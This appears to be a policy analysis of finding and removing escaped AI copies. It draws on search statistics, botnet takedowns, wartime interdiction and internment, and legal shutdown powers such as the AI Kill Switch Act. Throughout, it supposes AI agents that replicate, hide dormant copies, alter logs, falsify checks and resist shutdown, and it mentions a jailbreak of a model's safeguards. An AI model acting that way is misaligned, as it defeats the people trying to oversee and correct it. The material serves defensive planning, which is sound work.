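A search that finds nothing only limits how many copies could remain. Suppose investigators check n machines chosen at random and find no copy on any of them. If a share p of all machines held one, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The investigators can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 3/n. If they check 300,000 machines out of 100 million, as many as 1,000 could still hold a copy.

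Ruling out a single copy with the same confidence would mean checking 95 million machines. If the scanner misses one copy in ten, even checking all 100 million would not be enough. Comparing two searches can estimate how many affected machines remain, but not when neither search finds anything, because the formula then gives 0/0.

Repeated searches can still be worthwhile. Suppose responders think there is a 50 percent chance that one copy remains, and each search would find it 90 percent of the time. After one empty search, the chance that it remains is

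(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 percent.

A second empty search lowers the chance that a copy survives to about 1 percent if the searches fail independently, but they may not. Every online search would miss a copy on an unplugged disk. If there is a 20 percent chance that a surviving copy is on such a disk, no number of online searches can bring the overall chance of survival below about 17 percent.

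Records of copying would be better evidence. Investigators who recover one machine in a chain of replicas can trace large transfers from it, then repeat this at each destination until they have checked them all. Internet and cloud providers' records are more reliable for this than logs on the machine itself, which an agent could have altered.

A period without activity is weaker evidence that no AI copies remain than that a disease outbreak has ended. The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the virus's maximum incubation period. A stored file can stay inactive indefinitely, and a program that waits for restrictions to end will stay inactive for as long as they last.

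### What survived five malware takedowns

The closest practical evidence comes from takedowns, in which police and technology companies disable malicious software on large numbers of other people's machines. Most of these operations targeted botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control from their own servers.

| Target | Legal basis | Computers | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
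| Conficker (2008 onwards) | Voluntary cooperation, mainly by domain registries | Millions | Nearly a million infections after six years |
| Coreflood (2011) | Civil lawsuit, restraining order and warrants | Hundreds of thousands at the time | Infections on machines that nobody had cleaned |
| Emotet (2021) | Police powers in several countries | About 1.6 million | Other malware, and people able to rebuild the botnet |
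| Exchange web shells (2021) | US search warrant | Hundreds of servers | The original security flaw and any other hacking tools |
| PlugX (2025) | Nine US warrants; a French investigation | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Infected USB drives and offline computers |

The Conficker worm spread through a flaw Microsoft had already fixed, infecting computers whose owners had not installed the update. Each infected machine generated 250 domain names a day and tried to contact them. The worm's author needed to register only one to send new instructions, so the defenders had to block them all. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the volunteer alliance that blocked them. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day, and the alliance had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more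 than 100 countries. The alliance made some errors but kept the author from regaining control of the infected machines.

Cleaning the machines infected with Conficker went much worse. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, compared 62 countries and found no visible benefit from the national centres that some had set up to help owners remove malware. Conficker seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP computers. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator was not worth removing. Containing an AI successfully could weaken the motive to remove its remaining copies in the same way.

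The Coreflood malware recorded people's keystrokes to steal their bank logins. *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* explains that U.S. authorities seized five control servers and 29 domain names and put a substitute server in their place. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the substitute for instructions, the server sent back a command that stopped the malware. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command.

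The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that daily requests from infected computers in the United States to a server the government controlled fell by nearly 90 percent within about ten days. Requests also fell by more than 75 percent abroad, where no computer received the stop command, so much of the decline probably had other causes, such as antivirus companies catching up with malware that could no longer update itself. The government acknowledged that it did not know how many computers were infected, because one machine could send several requests a day or none.

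The FBI at first did not order Coreflood to delete itself because doing so risked crashing victims' computers, according to Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons*. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that the FBI later sent uninstall commands to about 19,000 computers belonging to 24 victims who had agreed in writing. In June it told the court that the substitute server was no longer necessary and was using up staff time. It acknowledged that Coreflood would start running again on the machines that still had it.

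In this case, the authorities knowingly lifted a restriction while copies survived. They could accept the risk because they still controlled the domains, so the criminals could not reach the infected machines or collect the stolen data. A surviving AI agent might not need instructions, and cutting it off from its operator would then give much less protection.

Criminals used Emotet to install other malware on the computers it infected. Eight countries took part in an operation to disrupt it, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Police replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says the file cut those computers off from the botnet but did not remove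 the other malware. In November 2021, security researchers saw Emotet spreading again, with help from computers infected by another botnet, TrickBot. Disabling copies had not stopped people from making and distributing new ones, and the same would be true of an open-weight agent.

The Exchange operation dealt with web shells, small programs that hackers had left on companies' email servers to let themselves back in. Owners had removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained. In April 2021 the FBI sent a command through each remaining shell that made the server delete it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange* (2021) says each shell had its own file path, which made it harder for owners to find but let the FBI delete only the shell. The FBI did not repair the flaw or look for other hacking tools.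 Deleting an AI's weights from a hijacked server would similarly leave any stolen passwords valid and the way in open.

PlugX, a spying tool used by Chinese state-sponsored hackers, could spread on USB drives. Sekoia, a French security company, paid $7 to take over the internet address of one of PlugX's control servers (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*). The malware included a command to delete itself. The FBI tested that the command did not affect infected computers' legitimate functions, then used it between August 2024 and January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware Used*.

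That command left PlugX on any USB drive that was not plugged in at the time, as SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* points out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, but only ten took part in the disinfection.

### The No-IP seizure

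Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains in 2014 shows that a takedown can harm far more innocent users than criminals. No-IP gives customers a fixed internet name for a computer whose numerical address keeps changing. Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that criminals were using about 18,000 of these names to control malware. The court issued an order without first hearing from No-IP, and on 30 June Microsoft took control of more than 20 of the company's domains.

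Microsoft intended to block the malicious names and let all other traffic through, but its servers could not handle the load. No-IP said that about 4 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. On these figures, fewer than one in 200 of the affected names was malicious. Microsoft returned the domains within days. The companies settled in July, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

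No-IP also said that Microsoft had never asked it to block the names. Secrecy can be necessary when a warning might reach the criminals, but the judge then hears only one side and may not learn that the plan depends on an untested filter. Anyone seeking a similar order against a cloud provider or model host should have to show that the filter works at full load, and should have a way to reverse the seizure within hours.

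### One warrant for many districts

Judges in the 94 US federal judicial districts could once generally issue search warrants only for property in their own district. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since 1 December 2016, added two exceptions for remote searches. One applies when somebody has used technology to conceal a computer's location. The other applies to investigations of hacking that has damaged computers in five or more districts, as most botnets do.

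The second exception allowed a court in Texas to authorise the Exchange operation and one in Pennsylvania to authorise the removal of PlugX. Agents must carry out a Rule 41 warrant within 14 days, which probably explains why the PlugX operation used nine warrants over about four months.

Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the change. They objected that:

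- Congress never voted for it, because amendments to the rules take effect automatically unless Congress stops them.
- One warrant could reach thousands of computers whose owners were victims rather than suspects, although the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe particularly what agents will search.
- Government software might damage the computers.
- Some owners would never learn of the search.

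The Justice Department replied that the amendment only settles which judge can hear the warrant request. Investigators still have to show probable cause and meet the other constitutional requirements. Without the change, they might have to make the same request in dozens of districts while the malware spread.

The department's argument is reasonable when the file's location is known, and the later operations were narrow. The worry about notice is partly justified. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI deleted the shells without informing the owners or asking for their consent, then tried to notify them by email or through their internet providers.

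Removing AI copies would strengthen the privacy objections. To tell an unsanctioned copy from a lawful one, investigators might have to read its prompts, logs and working files, which could contain the owner's private data. The second exception might not apply to a copy on a server that someone had rented in the ordinary way, because nobody had hacked the server. US warrants also give no authority over computers in other countries.

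Investigators can sometimes take a milder step, such as a reversible block. When Russian military intelligence used a network of hijacked routers for spying, the FBI deleted the stolen and malicious files and blocked remote management of the routers. The U.S. Department of Justice says the block was reversible and would last until the owners regained full control. A similar block could quarantine a suspected AI copy while its owner explained why it was there.

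### How far malware is a guide

In all the operations except the one against Conficker, the authorities used the malware's own command or update system to disable it. An AI copy may have no such system, and an agent might ignore an order to delete itself. Malware developers have already made this method harder to use. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that Coreflood was old enough to accept commands from anyone who controlled its servers, whereas many newer botnets check that a command comes from their real operators.

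Ordinary malware has fixed code, so once researchers identify a version, antivirus software can recognise every copy. Compression or further training can disguise a model's weights, and an agent could rewrite the programs around the model even more easily. Conficker's author had to write and release each new version, but an agent might change its methods on every machine it entered.

Defenders have an advantage against large models because those models need expensive servers. Conficker could go unnoticed on an ordinary home computer because it needed almost no processing power. There are far fewer of these servers than home computers, most are run by professional staff, and their owners have a financial reason to find out what is using them. Companies removed thousands of the web shells themselves within weeks, which suggests that cleanup is faster on professionally run servers, but hundreds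 were left, so some owners will need help.

Active copies of large models should therefore be easier to clear than a botnet of the same size. Small models that run on home computers would be more like Conficker. Dormant copies of any size could be even harder to find, because botnet machines can at least be detected when they request instructions.

### Restarting systems and replacing hardware

Gruetzemacher suggests that systems should restart in a "safe mode", a restricted state for running checks, and stay there until responders have verified that the threat is gone. He thinks AI data centres may need a version of safe mode designed for loss of control. This version could, for example, start each server from trusted software on a separate device, keep the server off outside networks and load only models on an approved list. The checks should not rely on software already on the server,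 since an agent in control of the server could falsify the results.

If the authorities have contained an AI by cutting power but left networks in place, Gruetzemacher suggests that they might disconnect the networks before restoring electricity. Hospitals and homes would then get their power back, but any copies of the AI that restarted would be unable to spread.

He thinks replacing the computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. New hardware would not help if its owners loaded unchecked old backups onto it. He also considers leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely. However, a hidden AI would probably stay quiet, and the longer nothing happened, the more tempting it would be to lift the restrictions.

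Some risk will usually remain when the restrictions end, so the authorities have to decide how long to keep searching. In the earlier example, the chance that a copy remains is about 9 percent after one empty search and 1 percent after two. Suppose each search takes a day, the restrictions cost $1 billion a day, and a renewed outbreak would cost $100 billion. The second search is worth the extra day because it prevents about $8 billion of expected harm. A third would prevent only about $0.9 billion, so the authorities should lift the restrictions after the second and keep watching for new activity.

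Lifting the restrictions in stages changes this calculation. If the main danger is a large model, governments could restore payments, phones and most internet access first while inspectors kept checking the data centres. If the remaining restrictions cost $100 million a day instead of $1 billion, a third search becomes worthwhile. A fourth would still not quite be worthwhile, because it would prevent about $90 million of expected harm.

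## Precedents from war and policing: blockade, internment and street stops

Searching millions of machines for a few surviving copies means interrupting many people who have done nothing wrong. Governments have accepted disruption to innocent people before, when they stopped ships to look for weapons, detained foreigners in wartime and searched pedestrians for guns. Officials chose their targets in very different ways, and figures from some of these cases help show how often they were wrong.

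### The quarantine of Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building missile bases in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered the navy to stop more weapons from arriving and called the operation a quarantine. His officials wanted a name for something more limited than a blockade, which is traditionally an act of war and can cut off all of a country's trade.

*Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (Kennedy, 1962) was a narrow order. It banned surface-to-surface missiles, bomber aircraft, bombs, air-to-surface rockets and guided missiles, along with their warheads and support equipment. Food and fuel could pass, although the secretary of defense could add to the list of banned items.

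Kennedy also had the support of the Organization of American States, a regional body. On 23 October, the day after he announced the quarantine on television, it recommended that its members take whatever measures they thought necessary, including armed force, to keep such weapons out of Cuba. He cited the recommendation in the proclamation he signed that day, so the vote strengthened his legal position without delaying him.

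The navy could order any ship heading for Cuba to identify itself and its cargo, or to stop for a search. If officers believed that a ship was carrying banned weapons, they were to let it choose another destination wherever possible, and seize it only if it refused to divert. They could use force only in self-defence, or against a ship that disobeyed after they had made reasonable efforts to contact it. In either case, they could use no more force than necessary.

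The navy used little of this power. Soviet ships carrying military cargo stopped or turned back before they reached the line. A Soviet tanker identified itself and sailed on. On 26 October sailors boarded the Marucla, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter, found no banned cargo and let it go. One boarding is too few to estimate an error rate, and the US government had picked the ship partly because boarding it was less likely to provoke the Soviet government than boarding a Soviet ship.

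The quarantine could not remove weapons already in Cuba. A Soviet ship had delivered nuclear warheads on 4 October, nearly three weeks before the operation began. The missiles left because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. Kennedy ended the quarantine on 20 November (*United States. Proclamation 3504*, 1963), once Khrushchev had also promised to remove Soviet bombers.

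Interdiction of AI copies would have the same gap, since blocking new transfers does not affect copies that have already arrived. The procedure for handling ships carries over better. A cloud provider could ask the owner of a suspicious server to explain it, then block the server from sending very large files, and suspend it only if the owner did not cooperate. But a narrow list of prohibited items would be much harder to enforce, because encrypted weights look like any other large file, while a missile is hard to hide in a ship's hold. Nobody could lift the restrictions in return for a promise, either, unless a person controlled the copies and could be trusted to keep that promise.

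### Contraband control and the navicert

Britain had a harder time separating enemy goods from neutral ones in the First World War. Neutral ships carried goods for Germany alongside goods for the Netherlands and Scandinavia, and traders in neutral ports could always send their goods on to Germany. *Evasion or Enforcement*, a history of this campaign, explains that the "blockade" was really control of contraband, goods that a country at war may seize on their way to its enemy. Britain made it effective by vastly expanding the contraband list, the opposite of Kennedy's approach.

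In *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* (1917), Page, the US ambassador in London, sent Washington a British committee's account of how the system worked. A naval patrol spent about three hours on board each ship it stopped, and could send the ship under armed guard to a port such as Kirkwall. Customs officers there listed the cargo and sent the list to London. Usually on the same day, an intelligence department compared each item with its files on ships and traders, which were built from cables, intercepted letters and confidential reports.

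A second committee, which met daily, then released the goods, held them for further inquiries or sent them to a prize court, which decided whether Britain could keep them. The committee acted on weaker evidence than the court would accept, because its decisions were only provisional. If government lawyers later concluded that they were unlikely to win, the court released the goods.

Responders to an AI incident could use the same two standards, with a low one for pausing a suspected agent and a much higher one for deleting it. Records would matter as much as the standards. The British investigators looked for other evidence because a ship's own papers no longer proved where its cargo was going. A rented server's account details are similarly weak evidence, and a cloud provider that starts collecting other records only after the crisis begins will have little to check those details against.

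The British committee found no avoidable delay. It said it had received no specific complaints, although it had advertised for them at home and abroad. But the government was investigating its own system, and neutral traders who rejected the policy had little reason to take part.

Complaints resumed early in the Second World War. In December 1939 a member of parliament said that some neutral ships had waited 22 days for release, according to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates. The government replied that the long delays mostly involved large mixed cargoes whose lists had not arrived in advance. Its remedy was the navicert, a certificate that an exporter obtained before shipping the goods. Britain had issued similar "letters of assurance" in the First World War, and U.S. State Department papers from December 1917 record American efforts to get rid of them.

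Navicerts were voluntary at first. In July 1940, with Germany holding the coast from Norway to the Spanish border, Britain extended them to all goods going by sea to European ports. From then on, patrols could seize any consignment without a navicert and any ship without one of its own. The minister responsible told Parliament that this would reduce delays for honest traders and spare the navy unnecessary work (Hansard, 1940). Neutral countries would get enough navicerts for their own consumption but not for re-export, so the certificates also limited how much those countries could import.

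Patrols alone could not have enforced this. Ships outside the scheme also lost access to British-controlled fuel, repairs and insurance, according to Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. *Navicerts System*, from the same archive, reports that by January 1941 about four-fifths of the shipping tonnage outside enemy countries was under British control or in a linked scheme of ships' warrants.

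The blockade's error rate is unknown. A British government statement, printed in Papers Past's *The Total Blockade*, says that in the first year of the war officials received 63,525 applications for navicerts, considered the cases of 2,979 ships and ordered the seizure of 763,344 tons of cargo suspected of going to the enemy. The statement, which was wartime publicity, does not give the share of this cargo that a court later released or the amount of cargo that got through the blockade.

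Clearing legitimate traffic in advance helps mainly by leaving fewer innocent targets for the detector to flag. The earlier illustration had 10 million agents, 10 of them unsanctioned, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate agents. Suppose responders exempt agents with a valid certificate, and no unsanctioned agent has one.

| Legitimate agents with certificates | Innocent agents flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
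|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 100 | 9% |

The gain is large only if nearly everyone takes part. The exemption also gives agents a reason to steal certificates. If half of the unsanctioned agents had stolen certificates, the detector would miss that half, and the chance that a flag is right would fall to about 5 percent in the last row. In the First World War, Britain accused Germany of misusing American passports to get German agents safe passage, according to documents published by the U.S. State Department. A navicert did not guarantee a ship passage, and patrols could still search it. Responders would likewise need to check some certified agents at random.

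*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes a measure similar to Britain's pressure on uncertified ships. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms would have to verify who their customers were, or at least that they were human. Britain could apply such pressure because it had a dominant navy and controlled much of the world's ship fuel and insurance. No country has that much control over computing, so several would have to recognise one another's certificates.

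### Britain's internment of people it had already cleared

When war began in September 1939, about 70,000 Germans and Austrians living in Britain became "enemy aliens", including most of the Jewish refugees from Nazi persecution. The government set up about 120 tribunals to examine all those over 16. The National Archives (2015) reports that the tribunals had nearly finished by February 1940, after some 73,000 cases. They put fewer than 1 percent in Category A, for internment. People in Category B stayed free under restrictions, and about nine in ten went into Category C, with no restrictions.

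After Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and France in May 1940, many people in Britain feared that a "fifth column" of secret enemy supporters would help Germany invade Britain too. On 11 May the home secretary, Sir John Anderson, ordered the internment of all German and Austrian men in a zone along the east and south-east coasts, whatever their category. He then let chief constables detain anyone in Category C whose reliability they doubted. When a member of parliament asked in June whether many refugees were being interned without any reason given, Anderson answered that this was "perfectly true", according to Hansard (1940). By July, internment had become the general policy for men of enemy nationality.

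The table compares the tribunals' decisions with the total that Anderson's successor, Herbert Morrison, gave in October, as recorded in Hansard (1940).

| Category | Tribunals' decision | People in the category, February 1940 | German and Austrian civilians interned by October 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intern | 569 | 1,700 |
| B | Restrict | About 6,700 | 5,000 |
| C | Leave free | About 66,000 | 13,200 |
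| None | No tribunal decision | – | 2,300 |

It is unclear why Morrison's figure for Category A is so much higher, though officials may have reclassified some people. The difference does not affect the main result. A tribunal had examined and cleared about 60 percent of the internees, and these people made up a fifth of everyone in Category C.

Morrison, when asked how many internees were dangerous, said this was a matter of opinion and degree and "cannot be answered statistically". There is therefore no official false-alarm rate, but the releases give some idea of it. About 8,000 internees were free by December 1940, of whom 1,273 had applied to join the Pioneer Corps, a labour unit of the British army. By 1942 fewer than 5,000 people remained interned. The National Archives' *Home Office* catalogue says the government came to recognise that it had acted "precipitately".

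To relieve crowded camps, Britain shipped more than 7,500 internees overseas. On 2 July a German submarine sank one of the ships, the Arandora Star, which was carrying 712 Italians, 438 Germans and 374 British crew and soldiers. More than half of those on board died. The government had described internment as a precaution it could later review, but releasing internees later could not undo these deaths.

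Ministers could argue that the threat of invasion justified acting on weaker evidence, because failing to detain a dangerous person would now do much more harm. That is a reasonable argument for detaining more of Category B, but a much weaker one for Category C, because the government had learned almost nothing new about the people in it. Guarding and feeding them also took soldiers, camps and ships that Britain needed.

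An advance register of trusted AI agents could fail in the same way. After a frightening attack, officials might shut down every agent using a particular model, including those that had passed every check, because sorting them again seemed too slow. The register would protect legitimate users only if officials had to follow it even when they were most afraid, for example if they needed new evidence about a certified agent before they could stop it.

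### The removal of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorised the US Army to exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast without first giving them individual hearings. About two-thirds of them were American citizens.

The government had evidence that supported a narrower policy. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had investigated Japanese Americans in California, estimated in January 1942 that fewer than 3 percent, or about 3,500 people nationwide, might act as saboteurs or agents. Even on that estimate, removing everyone would have been a mistake in about 97 cases out of 100. Ringle thought the authorities had already identified or detained the most dangerous people, and he recommended judging the rest individually.

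General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, wrote that the absence of sabotage so far was "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come. This is backwards, because loyal people would not commit sabotage and disloyal people might, so each quiet week makes disloyalty slightly less likely. Responders searching for dormant AI copies could easily make the same mistake by treating a machine's silence as a sign of infection, when it is evidence, though perhaps only weak evidence, that the machine is clean.

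Hawaii had actually been attacked, and about 158,000 people of Japanese descent lived there, more than a third of the population. The authorities detained fewer than 2,000 of them, and no wave of sabotage followed. One reason they detained so few was that the islands' economy could not run without the rest.

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the conviction of Fred Korematsu, a citizen who had stayed in a forbidden area. The majority accepted the military's judgement that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, pointed out that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 people in six months.

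In 1983 a federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence that contradicted its claims of military necessity. A commission set up by Congress found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American or a Japanese resident on the West Coast. It blamed internment on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". In 1988 Congress apologised and granted each surviving internee $20,000.

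The Supreme Court had relied on facts it could not check, supplied by the authorities who wanted to act. A judge asked to approve an emergency AI shutdown might be in a similar position, because the evidence could be secret, highly technical and held by the developer or agency making the request.

### Street stops in New York

Street stops provide the best figures on what happens when officers can act on little evidence. Under US law, the police may briefly stop a person if they can point to facts that give them a reasonable suspicion of crime, which is a lower standard than they need for an arrest. To frisk someone, they must also reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous.

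*Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, reviewed the 4.4 million stops that the city's police made between January 2004 and June 2012. Both sides accepted the following figures.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| All stops | 6% led to an arrest and 6% to a summons; 88% led to no further action |
| Frisks (52% of stops) | 1.5% found a weapon |
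| Searches inside clothing (8% of stops) | 9% found that the object the officer had felt was a weapon; 14% found other contraband |

The police therefore frisked about 67 people for each frisk that found a weapon. A reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong, so the 88 percent is not the share of stops that were unlawful. The judge, Shira Scheindlin, found that at least 200,000 stops lacked reasonable suspicion and that the true number was probably far higher. The records came only from the officers, who did not fill in a form for every stop and could justify a stop by ticking a box such as "furtive movements". Between 2004 and 2009, the share of stops for which the officer named no specific crime rose from 1 to 36 percent.

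An AI monitoring system could develop the same problem. If reviewers can pause an agent just by selecting "unusual activity", nobody can later tell whether the pause was justified. Reviewers should have to record what they saw and what they suspected before they learn the result.

The errors also fell unevenly. Black people made up 52 percent of those stopped but about 23 percent of residents. The police seized weapons in 1.0 percent of stops of black people and 1.4 percent of stops of white people. A lower success rate for one group suggests that officers stopped its members on weaker evidence, but does not prove it, because an average does not show how strong the evidence was in borderline cases. Cloud companies could make the same comparison between large and small customers, or between countries, to check for signs that they pause some customers' agents on weaker evidence.

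Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated people's constitutional rights, but she did not decide whether the stops reduced crime. Supporters said the stops deterred people from carrying guns, and a low rate of gun finds cannot disprove that. Recorded stops fell from about 686,000 in 2011 to under 13,000 in 2016, and murders fell by about a third over the same years. Many other things affect the murder rate, but the city clearly did not need stops on the old scale to keep it down.

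This defence would be even weaker for AI, because random checks will not deter an agent that does not know about them or does not care about being stopped. Searches of AI agents would have to be justified by what they found.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

*The Law of Stop* (2026) examines how the law has dealt with stopping escalators, process plants and railways, as a comparison for stopping AI agents. The danger on an escalator is easy to see, and pressing the stop button is generally safe. In more complex systems the danger is harder to see, and stopping one part can cause failures elsewhere. AI agents might also resist being stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI released without safeguards to a rogue state, because it could pay for its activities through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as North Korea has.

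Precedents involving machines are a good guide to the dangers of stopping the right system, but they are little help with the danger of picking the wrong one. The parallels with navicerts, internment and street stops, which do not come from these writers, are useful mainly for that second problem. The rogue-state comparison suggests a blockade, which works partly by changing a government's mind. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an uncontrolled AI may not weigh threats and costs as a human adversary does, and that sanctions and even force may lose their effect once it can replicate and secure its own computing power. Khrushchev could order his ships to turn around, but responders to an uncontrolled AI may have nobody to negotiate with, and would then have to stop the copies directly.

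Missing some targets is also more serious when they can replicate. A navy that intercepts 90 percent of an enemy's imports keeps them at that reduced level for as long as its patrols continue. If responders remove 90 percent of the copies in an outbreak that doubles daily, and then stop, the outbreak returns to its original size in a little over three days.

Mistakenly pausing an agent, on the other hand, can do much less harm than mistakenly interning a person, who cannot get the lost time back. A paused agent can usually resume where it left off, unless the provider has deleted its files or it was doing urgent work, such as routing ambulances.

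Judging by group also makes more sense for AI models than for people. British officials could infer very little from nationality about whether a particular refugee was dangerous. Instances of one model run on identical weights, so if one attacks a network, others with the same task and tools may well do the same. But tasks and tools vary widely. During the attack on Hugging Face, customers were using one of the models involved for ordinary work. The model, the task and the safeguards together are therefore a much better category for a shutdown than the model alone.

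The law does not clearly give AI agents rights, so stopping one does not raise the same questions as detaining a person. But the agent's users and owners have rights, such as property and privacy rights, and they are harmed if the stop is a mistake. A person stopped in the street knows it, but the owner of a paused agent may notice only that some work has not arrived. A patient whose hospital relied on the agent may never find out why an appointment was cancelled.

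## Who may order a shutdown and how the power can be abused

A mistaken shutdown can harm people who never learn why it happened, so it matters who can order one and who can overrule the order. In late 2026 most of this power comes from ownership and contracts. Developers can stop agents on their own machines, and their terms of service let them suspend customers. Cloud companies' terms usually let them suspend a server that threatens other people's systems. Developers and cloud companies can act within minutes because they don't need a judge's permission. However, a developer has no contract with someone running a stolen copy.

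The organisation that deploys an agent can stop it too. In IDM's *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia argues that deployers should answer for their agents instead of leaving that to the developer. He wants boards to approve a statement of what each agent may decide and when it must hand over to a person, and he treats a kill switch as a last resort. In a crisis, responders could also use these statements to check what an agent had permission to do.

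Governments can seek court approval, as the FBI did when it obtained Rule 41 warrants to delete malware from victims' machines. They can also stretch laws written for another purpose.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company now needed a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Presumably it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

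Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). No agent had escaped. The company called this a narrow potential jailbreak and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check its account because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

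Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the law requires before new controls on an emerging technology. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

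The US government can therefore already take a commercial model offline within about a day. Some observers suspected that it had singled out Anthropic, because the Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. The timing does not prove this, and the Amazon research gave officials a separate reason to worry. But when the reasons are secret, the public cannot tell a justified order from a vindictive one. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it uses a transparent and fair process set out in law.

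### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create such a process. It would apply to any company that operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year, so it could extend the law to more companies without a vote in Congress.

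Any of the following would permit an emergency order, as long as it happened outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown controls;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

The secretary of homeland security would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The company might have to stop running the model, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. It would also have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm its compliance, which the department would then check.

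A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Customers who lost the service would have no right of appeal under the bill.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would be ruinous for a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might prefer to pay the fine rather than obey the order. The attorney general could then ask a court to enforce it.

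Supporters have a strong argument for the duty to maintain a working switch. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. OpenAI's ten-day shutdown suggests that developers do not automatically have this ability. The same release complains that officials had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, and cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll question probably doesn't measure voters' views on secret orders or a lack of compensation.

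The bill's text may not cover either the Hugging Face attack or the problem with Anthropic's models, although the release also claims that it addresses both. Broadband Breakfast notes that the main model in the July attack was unreleased and was being used in a test. The June problem was a weakness in a safeguard, with no reported incident of the kind the bill lists. An order would also bind only the company whose system was involved, so it could stop agents on that company's machines but not an open-weight replica on a hijacked server.

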